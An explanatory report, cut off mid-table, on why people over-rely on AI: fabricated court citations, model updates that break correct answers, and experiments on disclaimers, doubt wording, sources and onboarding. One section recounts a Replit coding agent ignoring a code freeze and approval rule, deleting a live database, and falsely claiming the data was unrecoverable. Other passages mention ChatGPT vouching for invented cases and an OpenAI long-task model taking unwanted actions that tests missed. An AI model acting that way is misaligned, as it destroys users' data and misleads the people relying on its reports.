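Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because opposing lawyers and judges check the citations. In the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 over citations invented by ChatGPT. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used it for research, testified that he had wrongly believed it could not make up cases. Like the participants who questioned the chatbot about the moon, he had tried to check an answer with the system that produced it, asking ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered that it was.

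The lawyer's claim that he made an honest mistake is plausible, even though he faced a penalty and had an obvious reason to make it. If he had known the cases were invented, he could have expected the other side to find out. But his belief that the cases were real doesn't fully explain why the lawyers stood by the citations even after Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find the cases. Standing by the citations contributed to the court's decision to sanction the lawyers.

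Invented citations have kept appearing in court filings. A public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The cases include filings by both lawyers and people representing themselves. In 2024, a British Columbia court ordered a lawyer who had cited invented cases in a child custody dispute to pay costs and review all her files. The next year, an Ontario judge ordered another lawyer to explain why she shouldn't be held in contempt.

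Schwartz's explanation is less convincing for lawyers who made the same mistake years later. By then, the problem was so widely publicized that many must have known chatbots can invent cases. Some may have believed that newer systems no longer did so, while others may have known the risk but lacked the time or willingness to check. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that awareness of the risk may not be enough when checking is optional, burdensome or easy to skip.

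Court decisions can't fully settle which explanation is right, because a court can sanction a lawyer for invented citations without deciding what the lawyer believed about the chatbot. Lawyers have a duty to check citations whatever they believe. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat invented citations as failures of professional checking, not as excusable errors by a tool.

### How much harm happens in ordinary use?

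Like the experiments on clinicians, chatbot experiments with planted errors can't show how often people are harmed in ordinary use, because the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. In these chatbot experiments, the error rate ranged from half the time in the puzzle experiments to nearly always in the film quiz.

People may adopt chatbot errors at a different rate in ordinary use than in experiments. Someone with a severe headache has more reason to seek a second opinion than someone answering a film question for a few cents. But months of good answers from the same chatbot could make people less careful, and participants in short experiments haven't had that experience. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't fully reproduce the ways chatbots go wrong.

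The medical study avoids some of these problems because its models' mistakes occurred naturally and its control group shows how people did without a chatbot. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right action, so the study provides no evidence that using a chatbot led to worse decisions overall about where to seek treatment. But none of the participants was ill, and the study didn't follow anyone through treatment.

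The legal database records real errors in real cases, but only those that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with chatbots, so we can't tell what share of them the 1,434 cases represent.

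## Does the hazard shrink as AI systems improve?

When an AI system makes fewer errors, a user who trusts it too much runs into fewer of them. But people may check a better system less carefully and give it more important work. Which effect is larger depends a lot on where the remaining errors are.

### Fewer errors, and less practice at spotting them

The user in the earlier illustration has 80 routine tasks and 20 unusual ones, and gets 85% of each kind right without the AI. Suppose a new version of the AI gets 99% of the routine tasks right, up from 95%, but still gets only 40% of the unusual ones right.

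| What the user does | Tasks right with the old version | Tasks right with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Delegates everything | 84 | 87.2 |
| Does everything alone | 85 | 85 |
| Delegates only the routine tasks | 93 | 96.2 |

A user who delegates everything can now expect 12.8 errors instead of 16, so the same misplaced trust does less harm. But 12 of the 12.8 errors are on unusual tasks. Not knowing where the capability boundary lies still adds 9 errors, the same number as before.

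A better AI can increase the harm. Someone who is 85% accurate and knows only the AI's average accuracy will switch from doing everything alone to delegating everything once that average rises above their own, to about 87%. Over 100 tasks, they make fewer errors in total, but their errors on unusual tasks rise from 3 to 12. If those errors are five times as harmful as routine ones, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 27 routine errors to about 61.

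Rarer errors also give people less reason to check. If the error rate on routine answers falls from about one in 20 to one in 100, a user who checks every one does the same work but finds fewer mistakes, and gets less practice at recognising them.

If people check an AI's answers less carefully as it improves, the effect depends on how careful they were to begin with. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%. A user who caught 90% of the errors before the improvement missed 1 per 100 answers. If that user now catches only 40%, they miss 1.2, which is slightly worse. But a user who caught only half of the errors missed 5 per 100 answers, and will now miss at most 2 even if they stop checking altogether. Carelessness is therefore most likely to cancel out an improvement among people who were catching nearly all the errors, such as skilled professionals.

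The evidence that people check a system's output less as the system improves is mostly indirect. In the diagram experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, people who had seen fewer errors bid more to use the tool, but a bid doesn't measure how carefully someone would check the result. Radiologists using the blood clot detector overruled it less often in its second year, though they may have learned that it was usually right. The bids also give some reason for optimism, because they changed much less than the error rate warranted. If reliance generally responds that weakly to accuracy, users will keep most of the benefit of a better system.

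### Better at hard tasks, still wrong on easy ones

People could use a very capable system safely if it made errors only on tasks that look difficult, because they would know when to check. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLMs were developing in this direction in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*.

The researchers studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, including ten from OpenAI that ranged from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-4. The models added numbers, unscrambled words, answered questions about geography and science, and did practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers worded each kind of task in 15 ways. They sorted the models' responses into right answers, wrong answers and responses that avoided answering. They also surveyed people about how difficult the tasks seemed.

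Newer and larger models gave more correct answers, and all models did worse on tasks that people found harder, so people's sense of difficulty helped somewhat in predicting errors. But with few exceptions, such as GPT-4 on easy science questions, models could not be trusted completely at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty. None of Meta's LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest tasks.

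Addition shows how improvement can create this hazard. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so people were unlikely to use them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to start. A user might then ask a model to "Add 3913 and 92" and get a wrong answer, even though the same model answers "3913 + 92 =" correctly.

The newer models also declined fewer questions. Suppose an old model gets 30 of 100 questions right, declines 60 and gets 10 wrong, while a new one gets 65 right and 35 wrong. The new model gives more than twice as many right answers but more than three times as many wrong ones, and only wrong answers can mislead someone. This example is hypothetical, but the newer models in the study also gave more wrong answers as they almost stopped declining questions. Models also didn't decline hard questions much more often than easy ones.

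However, many of the old models' non-answers were text that had little to do with the question, rather than cautious refusals to answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later training reduced non-answers partly by penalising answers that sounded uncertain.

In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were right. They accepted wrong answers too often at almost every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the scrambled words, which are simple to check. Most participants were not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry.

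The newer models were more accurate, and the study's title calls them "less reliable" only in the sense that users couldn't find a safe range of tasks. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, which are now standard. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by late-2024 models, including o1-preview, an early reasoning model. They describe these examples as anecdotal, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the failures were.

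More recent models are still uneven. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had contributed to scientific research but could invent plausible citations and proofs. Most of the models in the car wash test in early 2026 gave the wrong answer to a question that almost any adult could answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how the company's coding agents perform on research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

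The last result is a little different from the others because an engineer might well expect writing such code to be harder than watching a training run. Uneven capability is a hazard only when users can't predict where the gaps will be. They might learn where the gaps are from experience if a system stays the same for long enough.

### When an update makes a correct belief wrong

AI systems often change. In the object-labelling game, players did worse with a more accurate version of the AI if it made new errors.

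Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the AI and the old version was right. A developer with millions of users can't find out what each of them believes. The researchers therefore also define a stricter standard, under which the new version must be right wherever the old one was. A score measures how close an update comes to this:

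compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The hospital-death model mentioned earlier scored 0.40, the lowest of the six updates the researchers tested. The tests used two types of simple model to predict hospital deaths, reoffending and unpaid loans. All six updates improved overall performance, but even the most compatible, at 0.76, got wrong about a quarter of the cases that the old model had got right.

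As a system approaches perfection, an update can break fewer of the tasks it used to get right. If the old version was right in 95 cases out of 100 and the new one is right in 98, the update can have broken at most 2 of the 95. The limit is much looser on tasks where the AI is still poor. An AI that gets 8 of 20 unusual tasks right both before and after an update could now be failing all of the original 8.

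Developers can make updates more compatible. In ordinary training, a model receives a penalty for each error. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty that applies only to examples the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on examples the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version preserve more of the old version's right answers. In the experiments, developers could have gained some compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility required a larger loss. A developer who cares only about average accuracy has no reason to accept this loss.

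LLM updates cause new errors too. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared old and new versions of small, publicly downloadable models. One question was how much a teacher earns in a week if she teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15. The older model, Qwen2.5, correctly answered $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, the total if you count only one weekday.

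The new versions were better on average in all six comparisons. But on 164 programming problems, in each of the five main updates, the new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems the old version had solved. These were small models, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's ability to reason before answering, so leading chatbots may lose a smaller share. *MUSCLE* (2024) also found that LLM updates introduced new errors, and more of them when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. It describes a training method that reduced these errors while mostly keeping the gains.

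Users would benefit from knowing which answers an update had broken. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as low confidence from the new model or a large change in the probabilities it assigned to words. Different signs worked best for different tasks and updates. The broken answers weren't simply the ones the old model had been least sure of, especially in programming. Chatbot users can't see these internal numbers, so they have even less information for spotting broken answers.

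Neither LLM study shows how much harm new errors do to users, which depends on whether they were still checking that kind of task.

### Judging today's AI by an old one

Updates also make low opinions of AI out of date. OpenAI claimed in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". OpenAI has a commercial interest in people thinking more highly of its products, but the claim is plausible. Someone who last tried a chatbot two years ago, or uses only a free version with a weaker model, has little direct experience of what the best systems can do.

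Even a recent impression of what AI can do can be wrong. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed "an invisible capability line" in November 2025 and could suddenly solve much harder coding problems. That is one person's view, but OpenAI's estimates for its research agents also show how quickly capabilities can change.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
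|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A researcher who concluded in March that agents fail at more than three-quarters of the shorter tasks would have been right then but badly wrong by October.

Underestimating an AI does more harm as the AI improves. In the illustration, a user who does every task alone because they think the AI is only 70% accurate used to get 8 fewer tasks right than they could have. With the new version they get 11.2 fewer right, a larger loss than the 9 tasks for a user who delegates everything.

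Underestimating an AI can also be dangerous. A doctor may dismiss a correct warning because an older system gave too many false ones. Someone who thinks of AI as a better search engine may connect it to their email or their company's database with too few limits, because they haven't considered what it could do there.

### Agents that don't stop when told

A user can be wrong about which actions an AI agent will take and which instructions will stop it. Pilots had a similar problem with autopilots that changed mode without a command. An autopilot has a fixed set of modes, but an agent with access to a computer can run almost any command its permissions allow.

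In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", which normally means nobody may change the live system. He had told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them, SFist (2025) reports.

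| | What Lemkin seems to have expected | What the software allowed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code freeze | The agent would stop making changes | The agent could still change the live database | It deleted the data |
| Approval | The agent would ask first | It could act without approval | It acted without asking |
| Recovery | Nothing could restore the data, because the agent had told him so | Replit had a rollback feature | Lemkin recovered the data |

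The first two rows have the same cause. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but the software didn't enforce this. A programmer may take "code freeze" to mean a lock, but here it was an instruction that the agent could fail to follow. Replit also hadn't separated the development database from the live one, so a mistake made while building the app could destroy real data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate the two databases automatically.

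Lemkin's attempt at recovery showed a more familiar kind of overreliance. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including its coverage of database changes, but Lemkin believed the agent instead. Like the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its own citations were real, he relied on the system that had made the mistake for information about it.

Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known how often AI systems say false things, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the claim that the data was gone. He may be too pessimistic about the deletion. If he had known that the freeze was only a request, he could have kept the agent away from data he cared about, though knowing this wouldn't have stopped the deletion once the agent had access to the live database.

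Most of the public record of the incident comes from Lemkin's own posts, and he didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so we can't check how clearly he worded the instructions. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of why it acted, since an LLM can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated incident record, describes permanent data loss, although Lemkin got the data back. The Stack doubts that the project was important enough for its database to count as a "production" system.

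The agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. Newer agents may follow instructions more dependably, but they also work for longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. If the chance at each step falls to 0.1% but the agent takes 1,000 steps, the overall chance is almost exactly the same.

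Developers can misjudge their agents too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when some OpenAI staff used a model the company had trained for long tasks, it failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, then restored limited access after building new tests, monitoring whole sequences of actions, and giving users more control over what the model was doing.

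## Do warnings and statements of uncertainty reduce errors?

Jason Lemkin thought he would have questioned his coding agent more if he had known how often AI systems say false things. Developers can try to inform users with a general notice that AI makes mistakes, words of doubt in a particular answer, or a number or picture showing the system's confidence. These messages can lower users' trust in an AI without reducing users' errors, and some can reduce errors while making users more confident.

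### General notices

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" is meant to remind people to check answers, but it contains no information about which ones are wrong. The user in the earlier illustration is 85% accurate alone. If a notice lowers their estimate of the AI's accuracy on every task from 95% to 90%, they still delegate everything, and if it lowers the estimate to 80%, they do everything themselves. In neither case do they delegate only the routine tasks.

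A notice could still help by making people verify answers, which this calculation leaves out, but there is little experimental evidence that it does. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to make diagnoses. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the standard warning did not change how the students used its advice.

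In a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates with advice from an LLM. Some saw a disclaimer throughout. Others saw highlighting on the words the model was unsure of, or got advice that only implied the answer. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. People seem to have followed less wrong advice mainly because they followed less advice overall. In some conditions, they also became more confident after following wrong advice or ignoring correct advice.

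Trust and errors diverged most clearly in a study by Spearing and colleagues (2025), who warned people in advance about AI as a source of information. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false content that an AI had written. Similarly, someone can believe that newspapers often get things wrong and still believe the article they have just read, because nothing in it looks wrong. The drivers who crashed on the Volvo researchers' test track had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

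If the researchers had measured only trust, the warning would have looked successful. Still, a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that a warning has no effect. A notice is so easy to display that even a tiny benefit could justify it, but it can't replace a safeguard.

### Did medical disclaimers disappear?

Chatbots may be including fewer warnings in their answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from common internet searches to models from five developers, asking each question three times. They recorded whether each answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

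Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested. The average fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo usually omitted disclaimers where they were most obviously useful. It included them in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medicines and how they interact.

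The researchers also tested models on medical images, and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the rest of their results. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. If we weight the four models and three kinds of image equally, the 2025 average is about 10%, which is still a drop but a much smaller one.

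How often a study finds disclaimers depends heavily on how it defines them. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, so an answer that urged someone with chest pain to call an ambulance could count as having no disclaimer. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* used a broader definition that included referrals, and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers.

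Studies have found widely different rates of explicit disclaimers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o included disclaimers in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% to zero during 2024. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports that two newer models, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, included a disclaimer in every answer to 25 text questions about low back pain but in none of their answers to five questions with images.

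Morton's headline, *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, is therefore too broad. Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through programming interfaces, so their results don't cover notices that a chatbot's website or app displays next to its answers.

They recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer. But their study didn't involve users, and the experiments on general notices give little reason to expect this to change what patients do. A disclaimer could be more useful if it appeared mainly on bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* checked whether this happens, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful.

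### Doubt in a particular answer

Phrases such as "I'm not sure" can show people which answers to check, and people respond to them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on trivia answers that began with various phrases.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
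| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Most people relied on answers phrased with "I would answer it's", although the phrase expresses no particular confidence. People seem to treat an answer that doesn't mention uncertainty much like one that claims to be fairly sure. The experiment used invented answers rather than real LLM output, so it shows how people interpret the phrases but not whether the phrases improve their decisions.

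Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether statements of uncertainty reduce errors. They recruited 404 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

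For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase expressing doubt. One group saw first-person phrases, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers got these phrases, so they were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones.

| Group | Final answers right | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Desire to use the AI (1–5) |
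|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | – | – | – |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 80.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 77.6% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 74.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |

People were significantly more accurate when the AI expressed doubt in the first person than when it expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt led to a smaller improvement, which could be due to chance. People's general opinion of the system's ability and honesty barely changed in any group, but they were less willing to use the version that expressed doubt in the first person.

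The first-person and impersonal wordings may have led people to explain the AI's uncertainty differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed it to the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often thought that the question was hard or the evidence conflicting. Someone who thinks so has less reason to expect another source to do better. A few participants thought the uncertainty was meant to avoid liability or make the AI seem more human.

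It's odd that random doubt helped at all, since it carried no information. The likely reason is that the AI was so bad. When half of an AI's answers are wrong, almost anything that makes people suspicious will help. An exploratory analysis compared answers with and without doubt:

| | AI right: final answers right | AI wrong: final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonal group, no doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
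| Impersonal group, doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |
| First-person group, no doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |

Impersonal expressions of doubt lowered users' accuracy by 11.7 points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held at any level of AI accuracy, adding impersonal doubt at random would make users less accurate whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time (15.2 ÷ 26.9). For first-person doubt, the threshold would be about 74% (8.4 ÷ 11.4). A highly accurate AI therefore has to express doubt mostly when it is wrong, or users will do better without the expressions of doubt.

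These numbers don't support the common worry that if a chatbot sometimes expresses doubt, people might take its other answers as guaranteed. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, the impersonal group got 32.8% right, almost the same as people whose AI never expressed doubt (33.0%), and the first-person group did better than both.

The data have weaknesses. The researchers excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, and nobody was asking about their own health.

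### Explanations, sources and length

LLMs usually give supporting details with their answers, which could help people spot mistakes or just make the answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 online workers. Each answered eight obscure factual questions with access to a fictitious LLM's responses, half of which were wrong. The researchers created the wrong responses by asking ChatGPT to justify the wrong answer, and they varied whether an explanation and links to sources appeared.

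The last two columns below are calculated from the first two, assuming that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way.

| What came with the answer | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall, AI 50% accurate | Right overall, AI 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
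| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Sources alone led to the most right answers in the experiment, but if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time, people would do better with both sources and an explanation. A designer who looked only at overreliance would remove the explanation and leave users of a more accurate AI worse off.

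Sources also made people more confident, even when the AI was wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Errors fell while confidence rose, the reverse of what happened with the warning about AI as a source.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened links still answered only 37.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may open more links, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of everything a chatbot cites.

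People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One wrong answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and the researchers had not added them on purpose, so differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

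An explanation's length is a worse guide to accuracy than consistency. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people, also recruited online, to estimate the chance that an LLM's answer was right. The errors came from the models themselves, but the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. In one set of experiments, they varied the wording and length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words, and its short ones had 34.

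People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC, which measures this ability and would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [B]".

This may come partly from training. Developers often train LLMs on people's choices between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models trained this way may learn to write explanations that are too convincing.

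In the same experiments, people were better at judging an LLM's answers when its wording matched its internal confidence. The researchers calculated this afterwards, using only the judgements of answers where "I am not sure" happened to accompany a low internal probability, "somewhat sure" a middling one and "sure" a high one. No participant used a chatbot whose wording was consistently reliable, and people who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

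### Numbers and pictures

A system can also show uncertainty as a percentage, a coloured label or a chart instead of words. A percentage is more precise than "fairly sure", which different people may read differently. However, people often misunderstand these numbers and charts, and Kim and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that even experts do.

Their review of earlier work includes some successes. In one experiment, people classified the sentiment of texts and answered questions better when the system displayed its confidence as a number. In another, people estimated house prices with help from an AI that showed its uncertainty as a dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equally likely price. The plot made them slow down and think more analytically. For a music recommender that expressed its confidence in words and colours, accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging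 overreliance, although people could still rely on the recommender too little.

A house price is one number, so one chart can show how uncertain the estimate is. A chatbot's answer may contain 20 claims, and "85% confident" doesn't show which of them are doubtful. Highlighting the uncertain words could show this, but highlighting was one of the three methods that generally failed to improve appropriate reliance in the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson.

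### What has to be true for confidence information to help

Information about an AI's confidence is useful only if it leads people to make better decisions. Suppose people replace the AI's answer with their own whenever its confidence is low. If *a* is the AI's accuracy on those answers and *h* is the accuracy of people's replacements, each replacement changes the chance of being right by *h* − *a*.

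In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when people rejected the LLM's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic weren't measurably better at judging the LLM's answers on it.

In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answering medical questions could search the internet. On a typical question, 93% of those without AI reported searching, compared with only 19% of those shown AI answers that expressed no doubt. Searching was a much better option than accepting a wrong answer, since people without AI got 64.7% right on the questions that the AI got wrong. Among people shown some answers with first-person doubt, searching rose from 23% on answers without it to 34% on answers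 with it.

The displayed confidence also has to track correctness, though it needn't be exact. In the example with routine and unusual tasks, displaying 70% confidence on unusual tasks when the AI's true accuracy is 40% would do no harm, because the user would still do those tasks alone. Displaying 90% would lead them to delegate everything.

### Can people trust what chatbots say about their own confidence?

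An LLM's confidence can mean the probability it assigns internally, the number it gives when asked, or the wording of its answer. These often differ. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but they were too high for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and somewhat too low for a version of GPT-4o on short-answer questions.

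Internal probabilities are harder to use for longer answers. An LLM can write the same true statement in many ways, so the probability of any one wording may be low even when the model would almost always give the right answer.

Kim and colleagues (2024) cite studies in which language models' expressions of both confidence and doubt poorly matched the accuracy of their answers. When researchers used prompts to teach GPT-3 to express its certainty, its statements of high certainty were especially unreliable. In 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues still described LLMs as unable to express uncertainty reliably.

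All the models in these measurements are old, so their scores may not apply to current ones. Whether models can reliably express their confidence in words was still a research question in 2026, when *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) appeared. A more capable model could be better at recognising its own errors, but higher accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time but says "I'm sure" every time, users can't tell from its wording which 5% of its answers are wrong.

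### The costs of warning people

Warnings take attention, and when the AI is good, most of them will be false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If every answer carries a notice, a user who takes it seriously has to check 50 answers for each error they find, and could reasonably stop checking. If the model instead expresses doubt about 100 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, the user has to check only about seven answers per error found, but gets no warning about the other five errors.

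Expressions of uncertainty can also lead people to reject good advice. In the impersonal group, when the AI's answer was right, participants still gave a wrong final answer 5.2% of the time if the AI expressed no uncertainty and 16.9% of the time if it did. Rejecting good advice could be as harmful as accepting wrong advice. The student in the medical study whose headache came from bleeding around the brain needed to go to hospital immediately. If a chatbot began that advice with "It's not clear", some people might wait.

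Frequent doubt may also stop people from using a system, since people wanted to use the AI less when it expressed doubt in the first person. This is good if the AI is wrong half the time, but bad if people turn to something less accurate. The wording that reduced errors most also made the product least appealing, so a company may have a commercial reason to leave out doubt that would help its users.

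## Does teaching people where a system fails reduce errors?

Researchers have tried teaching people which kinds of task a particular system often gets wrong, rather than warning them about AI in general. They call this training onboarding. In one pair of experiments, it raised accuracy on one task but had no measurable effect on another. A later study found that people got better at predicting an LLM's failures, but its design makes the size of the improvement very uncertain.

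### How the lessons work

Stringham and colleagues divide the method into four stages.

1. Researchers give a model test questions with known answers and separate those it got right from those it got wrong.
2. A program looks for failure patterns, which are describable kinds of question that the model often gets wrong, and puts each one into words.
3. Researchers turn each description into advice, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and people practise applying it.
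4. Researchers test whether the lessons helped.

Some failure patterns are too rare or too vague to be worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to choose between them:

coverage = (wrong answers within the pattern) / (all wrong answers)

error ratio = (wrong answers within the pattern) / (right answers within the pattern)

In the earlier illustration, the AI gets 16 of 100 tasks wrong, and 12 of those are among the 20 unusual tasks. Suppose five of the unusual tasks involve converting dates, and the AI gets four of the five wrong. The last column shows how many more tasks users who delegate everything would get right if they instead did the tasks in that row themselves, with 85% accuracy.

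| Pattern | AI wrong | AI right | Coverage | Error ratio | Extra tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 16 | 84 | 100% | 0.19 | 1 |
| Unusual tasks | 12 | 8 | 75% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Date conversions | 4 | 1 | 25% | 4 | 3.25 |

A warning about "all tasks" covers every error, but the user can only act on it by no longer using the AI. The date conversions have the highest error ratio but account for few of the errors. The user gains most from learning about the unusual tasks.

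The error ratio at which a user should stop relying on the AI depends on the user's own accuracy. Within a pattern with error ratio *r*, the AI is right 1/(1 + *r*) of the time, so a user with accuracy *h* does better alone only if *r* is greater than (1 − *h*)/*h*. That threshold is 0.18 for someone who is right 85% of the time and 0.89 for someone who is right 53% of the time. The second person should keep using the AI unless it gets nearly half of the answers wrong. Advice to avoid the AI can therefore help an expert but make a beginner less accurate.

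### Traffic lights and exam questions

In an early version of this approach, people studied examples and described the AI's failure patterns themselves. Only half described them accurately, and that half performed better. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a program to find and describe the patterns.

In each lesson, the person first answered an example and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then read a description of the wider group of cases it belonged to, with figures for how well people and the AI did on those cases and advice on whether to use the AI. At the end, people repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

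The researchers tried this on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos with help from an image model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that is now out of date.

| | Traffic lights: right | Exam questions: right |
|---|---|---|
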